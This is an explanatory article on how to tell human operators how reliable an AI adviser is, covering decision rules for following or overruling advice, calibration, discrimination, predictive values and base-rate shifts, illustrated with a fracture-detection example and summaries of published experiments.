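# Telling human decision-makers how reliable an AI is: track records, known limits and warnings of unfamiliar data

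## The decision to follow or overrule an AI

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) as an adviser. A program reads an X-ray, a loan application or a defendant's record and recommends an answer, and a person, the operator, makes the decision. In some fields the law forbids full automation. A person and a program together can also make better decisions than either would alone, because they often make different mistakes. To get that benefit, the operator has to judge when the program is right, but its advice usually looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

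In an invented example, a hospital tests a fracture-detection AI on 1,000 scans, 300 of which show a fracture. The AI flags 240 of the 300 and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 50 of the 700 scans without a fracture.

| | AI flags a fracture | AI does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No fracture | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The AI is right on 890 of 1,000 scans, or 89%. The operator, a doctor in the emergency department, reads the same scans without help and is right on 850, or 85%. The AI is more accurate overall, but the doctor on duty is looking at a single scan and sees nothing wrong with it, while the AI has flagged a fracture.

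### The decision rule

If a missed fracture and a false alarm are equally harmful, the doctor should follow the AI when, given everything the doctor knows, the AI is more likely than the doctor to be right about this scan. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) proves a version of this rule for a worker who answers first, then sees a recommendation and may switch to it. If the first answer is correct with probability p and the AI's recommendation with probability κ, the worker gets the most answers right by switching whenever p is at or below κ. The proof assumes that κ is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right.

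The decision should depend on everything the doctor knows, including the fact that the doctor and the AI disagree. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that one of them is wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 89% of scans and the doctor on 85%, and their errors are independent, so that the doctor is no more likely to misread a scan that the AI misreads than any other. The AI is then right and the doctor wrong on 0.89 × 0.15 = 13.35% of scans, and the reverse holds on 0.11 × 0.85 = 9.35%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 59% of the time. A doctor who knows only the two overall scores should still side with the AI, though its advantage is much smaller than "89% accurate" suggests, and a little knowledge about the particular scan can reverse the choice. If the doctor is 95% sure of this reading, and doctors that sure are right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives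 the AI about a 30% chance of being right, so the doctor should overrule it.

Knowledge about the AI can likewise change the decision, because 89% is an average over easy and hard scans. For an AI that reports a separate confidence for each case, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a switch-point, the confidence above which the operator does better to replace the original answer with the AI's.

The probability of a fracture at which a doctor should treat depends on how bad each possible error is. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* sets out the rule from Bayesian decision theory that the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a missed fracture is three times as bad as needless treatment, and let q be the doctor's estimate of the probability that the bone is broken,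 after taking the AI's output into account. Sending the patient home then has an expected loss of 3q, and treating has an expected loss of 1 − q. Treatment is the better choice when q is above 25%, whereas the threshold would be 50% if the two errors were equally bad.

If the AI does not flag a scan that the doctor finds suspicious, and the doctor, after weighing both views, puts the chance of a fracture at 30%, the doctor should overrule the AI even though it is probably right. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses the same three-to-one ratio in a case study, where it makes the expert more willing to accept advice that contradicts a healthy reading and less willing to accept advice that contradicts a diagnosis of disease. The ratio can be much higher. In a cancer example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* rates the harm of an unneeded intervention at 5, of an undetected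 disease at 95 and of a detected and treated one at 15. Catching the disease therefore prevents 80 units of harm, and the threshold for acting falls to 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

The operator's own effort is a cost too. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model an operator who either accepts a recommendation outright or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the task costs λ in time and attention. If the AI's chance of being right is h and the operator's is a, accepting is worth h − (1 − h)β and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The operator should accept when

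h ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

For the doctor, a is 0.85. With β at 1 and λ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.80, so the doctor should accept advice that is slightly less accurate than their own reading. If β, the penalty for a mistake, rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.84, because saving effort now matters little compared with avoiding mistakes. The model assumes that the operator is equally accurate on every case and that the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A hospital can't rely on either assumption. The model also describes only one way of working with an AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) lists others, including accepting whatever the AI recommends and solving the case before looking at the AI's advice.

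### Reliance and team performance

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Team performance is the quality of the final decisions that the operator and the AI make together. Researchers call it complementary performance when the team does better than either the operator or the AI alone, which in the fracture example means more than 890 correct decisions.

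If their errors are independent, the doctor and the AI are both wrong on only 1.65% of scans, so a doctor who always chose correctly between their own judgment and the AI's would reach 98% accuracy. The doctor's actual accuracy depends on how often they accept contradicting advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates team accuracy by adding the share of cases where both are right, the share where only the human operator is right and rejects the advice, and the share where only the AI is right and the operator accepts it.

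With the fracture figures, the doctor and the AI are both right on 75.65% of scans. If the doctor tosses a coin whenever they disagree, the doctor's final answer is right on 87% of scans, which is worse than the AI working alone. If the doctor instead accepts 80% of the AI's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice when they disagree, the figure rises to 93%.

These figures assume that the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent. If the AI were right on every scan that the doctor reads correctly, the doctor could add nothing and accuracy could not exceed 89%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds more generally that when human and AI errors are negatively correlated, rules that combine the two judgements can guarantee an improvement. A positive correlation reduces how much of the AI's signal a decision-maker can safely use.

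A user who cannot tell an aid's good advice from its bad can do worse with the aid than the user or the aid would do alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), an analysis from the late 1980s, gives an example in which the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them regardless of quality. That leaves less time for the rest, and the user's accuracy on those drops to 40%. Overall accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55%. A user who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect reaches 66%, which is still below the aid alone.

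The user and the aid together outperform the aid alone in a different version, where the user can predict 70% of the time whether their own answer would be right and leaves doubtful cases to the aid. Together they reach 74%, although this version does not penalise the time spent deciding. Lehner and colleagues concluded that considering advice is counterproductive unless the user can identify the situations in which the aid, or the user, is likely to fail. They added that developers had little reason to publicise those situations.

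### Appropriate reliance rather than high trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, centres on the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Its first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and it cites failures from both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

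In the fracture example, complete trust gives 890 correct decisions and complete distrust gives 850. An operator can exceed 890 only by following the AI on some scans and overruling it on others. An operator's stated trust is a poor guide to whether they are doing this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people can express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. Agreement also reveals little about reliance, since an operator who was already right would probably have given the same answer without the AI.

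How much people rely on an AI also depends on factors unrelated to its reliability. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images with the help of an AI and told them that it was right 85% of the time. They sorted 55% of images correctly on their own and 79% after seeing the AI's advice, which was still less than if they had always copied the AI. When workers knew that an evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched less and their accuracy fell to 76%, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy.

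The usual standard for appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is too strict for individual decisions because the operator cannot know the outcome in advance. A doctor who follows advice with a 90% chance of being right has decided well even if the advice turns out to be wrong, but a count of outcomes would record that decision as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such counts can mislead researchers. A team that does worse than its AI has, on the whole, followed the AI too little, yet most of the team's errors may come from accepting wrong advice.

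Another proposed benchmark is how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. Compared with that decision-maker, an operator can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. An operator who misjudges the AI's general accuracy may need only its test results, but knowing when to follow it takes information specific to each case.

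### From alarms to learned models

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered this problem in cockpits, control rooms and factories before modern AI existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures the names the field still uses: misuse (over-reliance on automation) and disuse (neglect of it). They traced much disuse to false alarms, which they attributed to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger occurs. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) added that operators may misjudge the value of the automatic and manual options. This fits the decision rule, which needs an estimate of both.

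An obvious way to help operators who misjudge a machine is to tell them how reliable it is. Lee and See recommended showing operators the automation's past performance and how it depends on the situation. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this to work. They had found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one. Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) suspected that this was partly because the studies had disclosed different statistics, all called reliability. They also noted that few of the studies had used a specific algorithm. Most had simulated an aid with preset rates of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

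A traditional alarm goes off when a sensor reading crosses a line that an engineer chose, and an operator can learn what sets it off. A learned model derives its own criteria from thousands of examples, so nobody has written down where it will fail, and its errors can surprise people. The freelancers in Almog's study, for example, were warned that their AI might do well on images that people find hard and miss some that look easy. A model's accuracy also depends on how closely new cases resemble the examples it learned from, so it may change when a hospital's scanners or patients change, even if the software stays the same. However, a learned classifier can attach a confidence to every answer, which a simple on-off alarm does not.

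An operator trying to estimate the AI's chance of being right can therefore draw on several kinds of reliability information:

- A confidence score is the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer to this case is correct. (How sure is the model about this scan?)
- Historical accuracy is the share of past cases, checked against the truth, that the AI got right. (How often has it been right before?)
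- A boundary condition is a describable circumstance beyond which the AI's accuracy is known to drop. (Is this a kind of scan on which it tends to fail?)
- A shift flag is a notice that the present case or population differs from the data on which developers trained or tested the AI. (Has it met anything like this before?)

The model produces the confidence score, while the other kinds of information come from records, testers, or separate programs that monitor the incoming data.

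## The model's own confidence score

The operator usually sees a confidence score as one number beside the answer, such as "fracture, 88%". Different kinds of model produce this number in different ways.

### How a model produces a score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It computes a raw number for each category and then converts these numbers into probabilities, usually with the softmax function. If the raw numbers are z₁ to z_K, the probability of category k is

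pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Suppose the fracture AI computes 2 for "fracture" and 0 for "no fracture". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of a fracture is 7.39/(7.39 + 1), or 88%. The model answers with the most probable category, and the confidence score is that category's probability. If the probability of a fracture were 12%, the answer would be "no fracture", again with a confidence of 88%. A doctor therefore needs to know whether a displayed percentage is the probability of a fracture or the model's confidence in its answer.

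The softmax makes a model's probabilities add up to 100%, but a model that gives a set of scans a confidence score of 88% may not be right on 88% of them. Developers can also run several versions of a model on the same case and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, turned these probabilities into scores in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 1. If the letters had probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the score for A would be 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

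Short trivia questions have no fixed list of answers, so the researchers had the model answer each one, then gave it the question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score was the probability the model assigned to "true", rescaled against the probability of "false".

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply may be a percentage or a phrase such as "I am not confident". This works even when the user has no access to token probabilities, but the model generates its reply as it does any other text. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which these scores were less accurate than scores read from the probabilities. A user can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

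### Calibration

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the scans to which it gives a score of 80%, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is a property of many cases together. A single wrong answer with a score of 95% doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets one in twenty of the answers it scores at 95% wrong.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the checked cases into groups, or bins, by score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

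ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the number of cases and nₘ is the number in bin m. In that bin, confₘ is the average score and accₘ is the share of correct answers. The fracture AI was right on 890 of its 1,000 test scans. Suppose its scores fell into three bins.

| Average score | Scans | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 3 points |
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 85% | 0 points |
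| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of the error, so the figure combines overconfidence on the easy scans with underconfidence on the hard ones. The ECE also depends on how the testers choose the bins, and Steyvers and colleagues note that it can underestimate the true error.

### Discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the operator judge a particular case. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. The first gives every answer a score of 80%. The second gives half of its answers a score of 95% and the other half 65%, and those answers are right 95% and 65% of the time, respectively. Both models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

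An operator who is right 75% of the time on both halves should always follow the first model, and will then be right 80% of the time. With the second model, the operator should follow the 95% answers and decide the other half alone. The operator will then be right 85% of the time, the average of 95% and 75%, and the whole gain comes from knowing which half is which.

Discrimination is the ability of a score to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC for short). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

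AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

By convention, a tie counts as half a pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The first of the two models has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its scores are tied, and the second has an AUROC of 0.73. The fracture AI's AUROC is 0.71 if every scan in a bin has the bin's average score.

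*Beyond Accuracy* warns against confusing this number with the AUROC that developers commonly report for a classifier. That AUROC measures how well the model separates positive cases from negative ones, such as broken bones from healthy ones. A fracture detector could score very well on it and still produce confidence scores that are little help in identifying its wrong answers.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence score and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always gives 80% has a Brier score of 0.16, and the model with two levels of confidence has 0.1375.

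Developers can often correct a model's calibration after training, but discrimination is hard to improve without changing the model, as Li and Steyvers pointed out in 2025 in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. For example, if answers with a score of 98% turn out to be right 95% of the time, a developer can display 95% instead. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUROC.

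Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and have measured it in people for years. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI should report its own metacognitive sensitivity to users, so that they know how far to trust its confidence in each answer. The paper draws on experiments in which two people looked at the same faint images and had to agree on an answer. Pairs who shared how confident they were did better than either person alone, if they were about equally good at the task.

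Lee and colleagues also caution that discrimination tends to rise with skill at the task, so they suggest a ratio that adjusts for skill and has an ideal value of 1. Their article presents an argument and a plan for experiments, but no data on whether operators could use such a report.

### Effects on the operator's decisions

*Beyond Accuracy* tested the effect of discrimination. Its 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 rounds and learned the correct answer after each round.

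The paper also derives the best result that an operator could reach. Let a be the operator's accuracy, assumed to be the same on every case, and θ the AI's. Let d be the distance between the average score of the AI's right answers and that of its wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 1. An operator who follows the AI only above the best switch-point has an accuracy of

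a[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)], where r = (logit a − logit θ)/d − d/2.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit x is ln(x/(1 − x)). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term covers the cases the operator decides alone, and the second covers the AI's right answers that the operator accepts. Participants were right 55% of the time before seeing advice, so the table compares the formula's result for an operator with that accuracy with the five groups' results.

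| AI accuracy | AUROC | Best accuracy by the formula | Accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised final accuracy by 11 points with no change in the AI's own accuracy. More surprisingly, in the last row, an AI that was no more accurate than the participants helped them more than a 66% accurate AI with an AUROC of 0.89. However, the participants got feedback after every round, which many operators don't, so they could learn how reliable the AI's scores were.

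*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study without such feedback that Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, points the same way. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The researchers called a label calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

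This experiment mainly tested discrimination, as defined above, because the labels either gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones or did the opposite. When the labels were reversed, participants followed confident wrong advice more often, and those who had started with a wrong answer mostly rejected right advice that came with low confidence. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap between the two kinds.

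Real models rarely have scores as informative as the best of these simulated ones, and they often do badly on the same cases as people do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw the confidence of a real, well-calibrated model, stated as the number of times out of 10 that its prediction was correct "on individuals similar to this one". This wording made the score sound like a track record, but the number was the model's own probability.

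Workers who saw the model's confidence score chose its prediction more often when the score was above 80%, while the others relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Yet final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. The model was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, so they couldn't expect to do better by using their own judgment when its score was low. They also already agreed with most of its predictions when the score was high.

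In the two-model example, suppose the operator is still right 75% of the time overall, but is right on 90% of the cases that the second model scores at 95% and on 60% of those it scores at 65%. The model is now more accurate than the operator on both halves, so the operator does best by always following it. Accuracy is then 80%, the same as with the uninformative model. A score helps an operator most when the cases that are hard for the model are not equally hard for the operator. The study was small, with nine workers in each of its eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

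### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied an AI's stated confidence and kept its accuracy fixed. In their first experiment, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three options, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

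| Average stated confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores that were 10 points too high or too low reduced the benefit participants got from the AI's advice by roughly 40%. Even after a practice phase, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that the scores were off.

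In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident and given feedback on its performance. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected good advice more often, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Their final accuracy didn't significantly improve.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict this. The researchers asked people yes-or-no questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes, then showed them advice with a confidence level. The "AI" was really the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time, while individual participants were right on 64% to 73% of questions, depending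 on the task. Even so, participants changed their response only about half the time.

The researchers trained a small model to predict how people respond to advice, and used it to find how to distort the AI's confidence scores in the way that would make people's final answers most accurate. It favoured strong exaggeration, which the researchers then tested on new participants. Final answers were more accurate with the exaggerated scores on nearly all tasks. When the researchers repeated the test in Britain, the exaggerated scores beat the undistorted ones by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

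The method works by correcting under-reliance. Suppose an operator with 75% accuracy follows the AI only when its score is at least 96%. If the two-level model displays its unexaggerated scores of 95% and 65%, this operator never switches and stays at 75%. If the display shows 97% instead of 95%, the operator follows the AI on the easy half and reaches 85%. But exaggeration hurts an operator who already uses the scores well. If the display also shows 80% instead of 65%, an operator who follows any score above 75% will follow the AI on the hard half too, and will fall from 85% to 80%.

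Exaggerating the AI's confidence is therefore likely to help when its advice is usually better than the person's own judgment and people follow it too little, as was the case in these experiments. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that they didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time, and that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. The second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests what could happen when users find out about the exaggeration.

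Another reason not to adjust a confidence score to be more persuasive is that some decisions depend on the actual probability. A doctor who should treat any patient with more than a 25% chance of a fracture can't use a score adjusted this way to decide whom to treat.

### What readers infer from a language model's text

Many people who use a language model never see its confidence score, so they judge its confidence from the way it writes. Steyvers and colleagues compared such judgments with the models' own scores. Across their experiments, 301 participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while participants who read the ordinary explanations did little better than chance.

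| Model | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. These models are now old, but the gap has less to do with their ability than with their text, which didn't convey the information that existed inside the model.

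The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. To test the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence score. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

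However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model, so, as in the income study, they had no better answer to turn to. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague would gain more from the same warning.

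*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026) found that people attribute more confidence to an AI than to a human who performs equally well, so leaving the score out doesn't make people cautious either.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent work suggests that discrimination is the weaker side of current language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found AUROC values clustered between 0.70 and 0.85 across models and methods. The GPT-3.5 score in the table above already falls in this range.

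The paper also calculates that, with such values, a model that withholds its doubtful answers would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 of them correct, fewer than 375 correct answers would remain, along with about 20 wrong ones. An operator who rechecks every low-scoring answer faces the same trade-off, but with extra work instead of lost answers.

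More accurate models tend to have better discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* compared 102 versions of older open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and discrimination. Some of the less accurate models still had unusually informative confidence scores, so buyers can't infer one figure from the other.

Self-rating is harder for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only 67% of the time, so the result can be doubtful even when every step gets a high score. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the standard measures miss much of this because they were developed from tests of classifiers, while an agent repeatedly has to decide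 whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or seek help.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the measures to whole tasks instead. They collect one confidence score per task and compare it with success or failure, using calibration, AUROC and the Brier score. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and combined the Brier score with measures of consistency and robustness into an overall reliability score. That score barely improved over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose. They say research is most urgently needed on consistency and on predictability, their term for how well confidence indicates performance.

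If a model's answers to the same question vary between runs, that limits how informative its confidence score can be. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models 161 tasks that involve reading laboratory images, such as gel blots and cell counts, and ran each model three times. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each averaged 26.5% correct but got fewer than 17% of the tasks right in all three runs. More than a third of each model's correct answers were therefore on tasks it also got wrong at least once.

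VIALS grades answers, not confidence, but its results imply that a calibrated confidence score for either model would have to average about 26% on these tasks. The researchers note that wrong answers may still sound fluent and scientifically plausible, so a scientist who judges by the text alone could easily assume a much higher figure.

### What a score leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated score with high discrimination doesn't show how anyone checked its calibration. Checking requires comparing the scores with the truth on a set of cases, as Zhang and colleagues did for their income model before they showed its confidence to anyone. An operator who sees "95%" can't tell whether the manufacturer, an independent tester or nobody has made the comparison.

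The number of test cases also matters. If a model was right on 19 of the 20 test cases with its highest scores, its measured accuracy on such cases is 95%. But a model whose true accuracy on them is 85% would get at least 19 right in about 18% of tests of that size.

The mix of cases matters even more. Suppose the developers calibrated the fracture AI at a hospital where 30% of scans show a fracture, and it gives a particular scan an 80% probability of showing one. A second hospital scans many more patients with minor injuries, so only 10% of its scans show a fracture. If fractures look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy bones, then by Bayes' rule a scan with the same score at the second hospital has only about a 51% chance of showing a fracture, though the display still reads 80%. The staff could discover the difference by comparing the AI's past scores at their own hospital with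 the confirmed diagnoses.

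## Historical accuracy and which number to report

A hospital can measure the historical accuracy of its fracture AI by storing every output and comparing it with the diagnosis that doctors later confirm. This calculation doesn't use the model's own confidence estimates, so overconfidence can't inflate the result. But the same record yields several different percentages, and an operator who sees the wrong one can badly misjudge the current case.

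### Five percentages from one record

Every answer from a yes-or-no detector falls into one of four groups. In its test, the fracture AI had 240 hits (fractures it flagged), 60 misses, 50 false alarms and 650 correct rejections (healthy bones it didn't flag). Its overall accuracy of 89% is the share of all answers that were hits or correct rejections.

A doctor looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are right. This is the positive predictive value, here 240 out of 290, or 83%. For a scan that the AI doesn't flag, the doctor needs the negative predictive value, which is 650 out of 710, or 92%.

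The hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which medical papers call sensitivity and specificity, are calculated from scans grouped by the bone's true condition instead of the AI's output. The AI flags 240 of the 300 fractures, a hit rate of 80%, and clears 650 of the 700 healthy bones, a correct rejection rate of 93%. These figures help someone compare two products, but the doctor can't apply them directly to a scan without already knowing whether the bone is broken.

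To get from these rates to the predictive values, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of all scans that show a fracture. If h is the hit rate, c the correct rejection rate and b the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

positive predictive value = hb / (hb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

negative predictive value = c(1 − b) / (c(1 − b) + (1 − h)b).

Suppose a walk-in clinic buys the same AI. Only 3% of the clinic's scans show a fracture, and the AI's hit and correct rejection rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 scans, 300 show a fracture, and the AI flags 240 of them. It also flags about 693 of the 9,700 scans without a fracture.

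| Measure | Formula | Hospital (30% fractures) | Clinic (3% fractures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all scans | 89% | 92% |
| Positive predictive value | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 83% | 26% |
| Negative predictive value | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 92% | 99% |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 80% | 80% |
| Correct rejection rate | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 93% | 93% |

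Overall accuracy rises at the clinic because the AI does better on healthy bones and the clinic sees more of them, but three out of four alerts are now false. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 97% of the clinic's scans, so high overall accuracy means little when the target is rare.

An alert that is right 26% of the time can still be worth acting on. A patient's estimated chance of a fracture rises from 3% to 26% after an alert, just above the 25% threshold for treatment if a missed fracture is three times as bad as needless treatment. The predictive value is even lower when the target is rarer. Du and colleagues describe an airport scanner that flags 95% of bags with a threat and clears 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are real.

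The calculation for the clinic assumes that its fractures are as easy to detect as the hospital's. If the clinic's fractures are smaller, as they may be, the hit rate will fall too. For this reason Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, a commentary on AI in radiology, recommend that hospitals run an AI on their own past cases. They warn that a manufacturer's hit and correct rejection rates may mislead even after correcting for the local base rate.

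Bernstein and colleagues also propose showing radiologists two error rates beside each score, each calculated by subtracting a predictive value from 100%. In their example, 98% of mammograms that score 0.2 or higher show no cancer, while 0.24% of those that score below 0.2 show cancer. A radiologist could then see that a score of 0.2 is a weak warning. However, the "0.2 or higher" group includes mammograms with much higher scores. If risk rises with the score, a mammogram that scores exactly 0.2 is less likely to show cancer than the group's average of 2%. Bernstein and colleagues describe how to test their proposal with radiologists but report no results.

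### Which figures help operators

Du and colleagues compared the effects of these figures on 60 university students operating a simulated drone swarm. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target. They could also switch to a second screen showing four photographs from the drones, one of which might contain a threat (a person). An automated detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent.

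Participants could accept the detector's verdict or check the photographs for themselves. They could see only one screen at a time, so checking hurt their steering. They could earn up to 10 points per trial for steering and up to 5 for detection.

Every participant completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. Threats appeared in 30% of trials. Each participant learned one kind of figure, practised calculating it from an example, and saw its value on the screen throughout.

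| Figures disclosed | Values (less / more reliable detector) | Silences accepted without checking | Total score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Positive and negative predictive values | 54% and 92% / 78% and 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% / 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

Participants who knew the predictive values or the overall accuracy earned significantly higher total scores than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates, and the whole gain came from steering. Neither detection accuracy nor stated trust in the detector differed significantly between the groups. Detection accuracy was 84% to 86% with the less reliable detector and 90% to 91% with the more reliable one.

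The predictive values seem to have helped by saving participants' attention. Participants who knew that 92% of silences were right mostly didn't check the photographs. Those who saw "87%" and "69%" couldn't directly tell how often a silence was right, and they kept checking.

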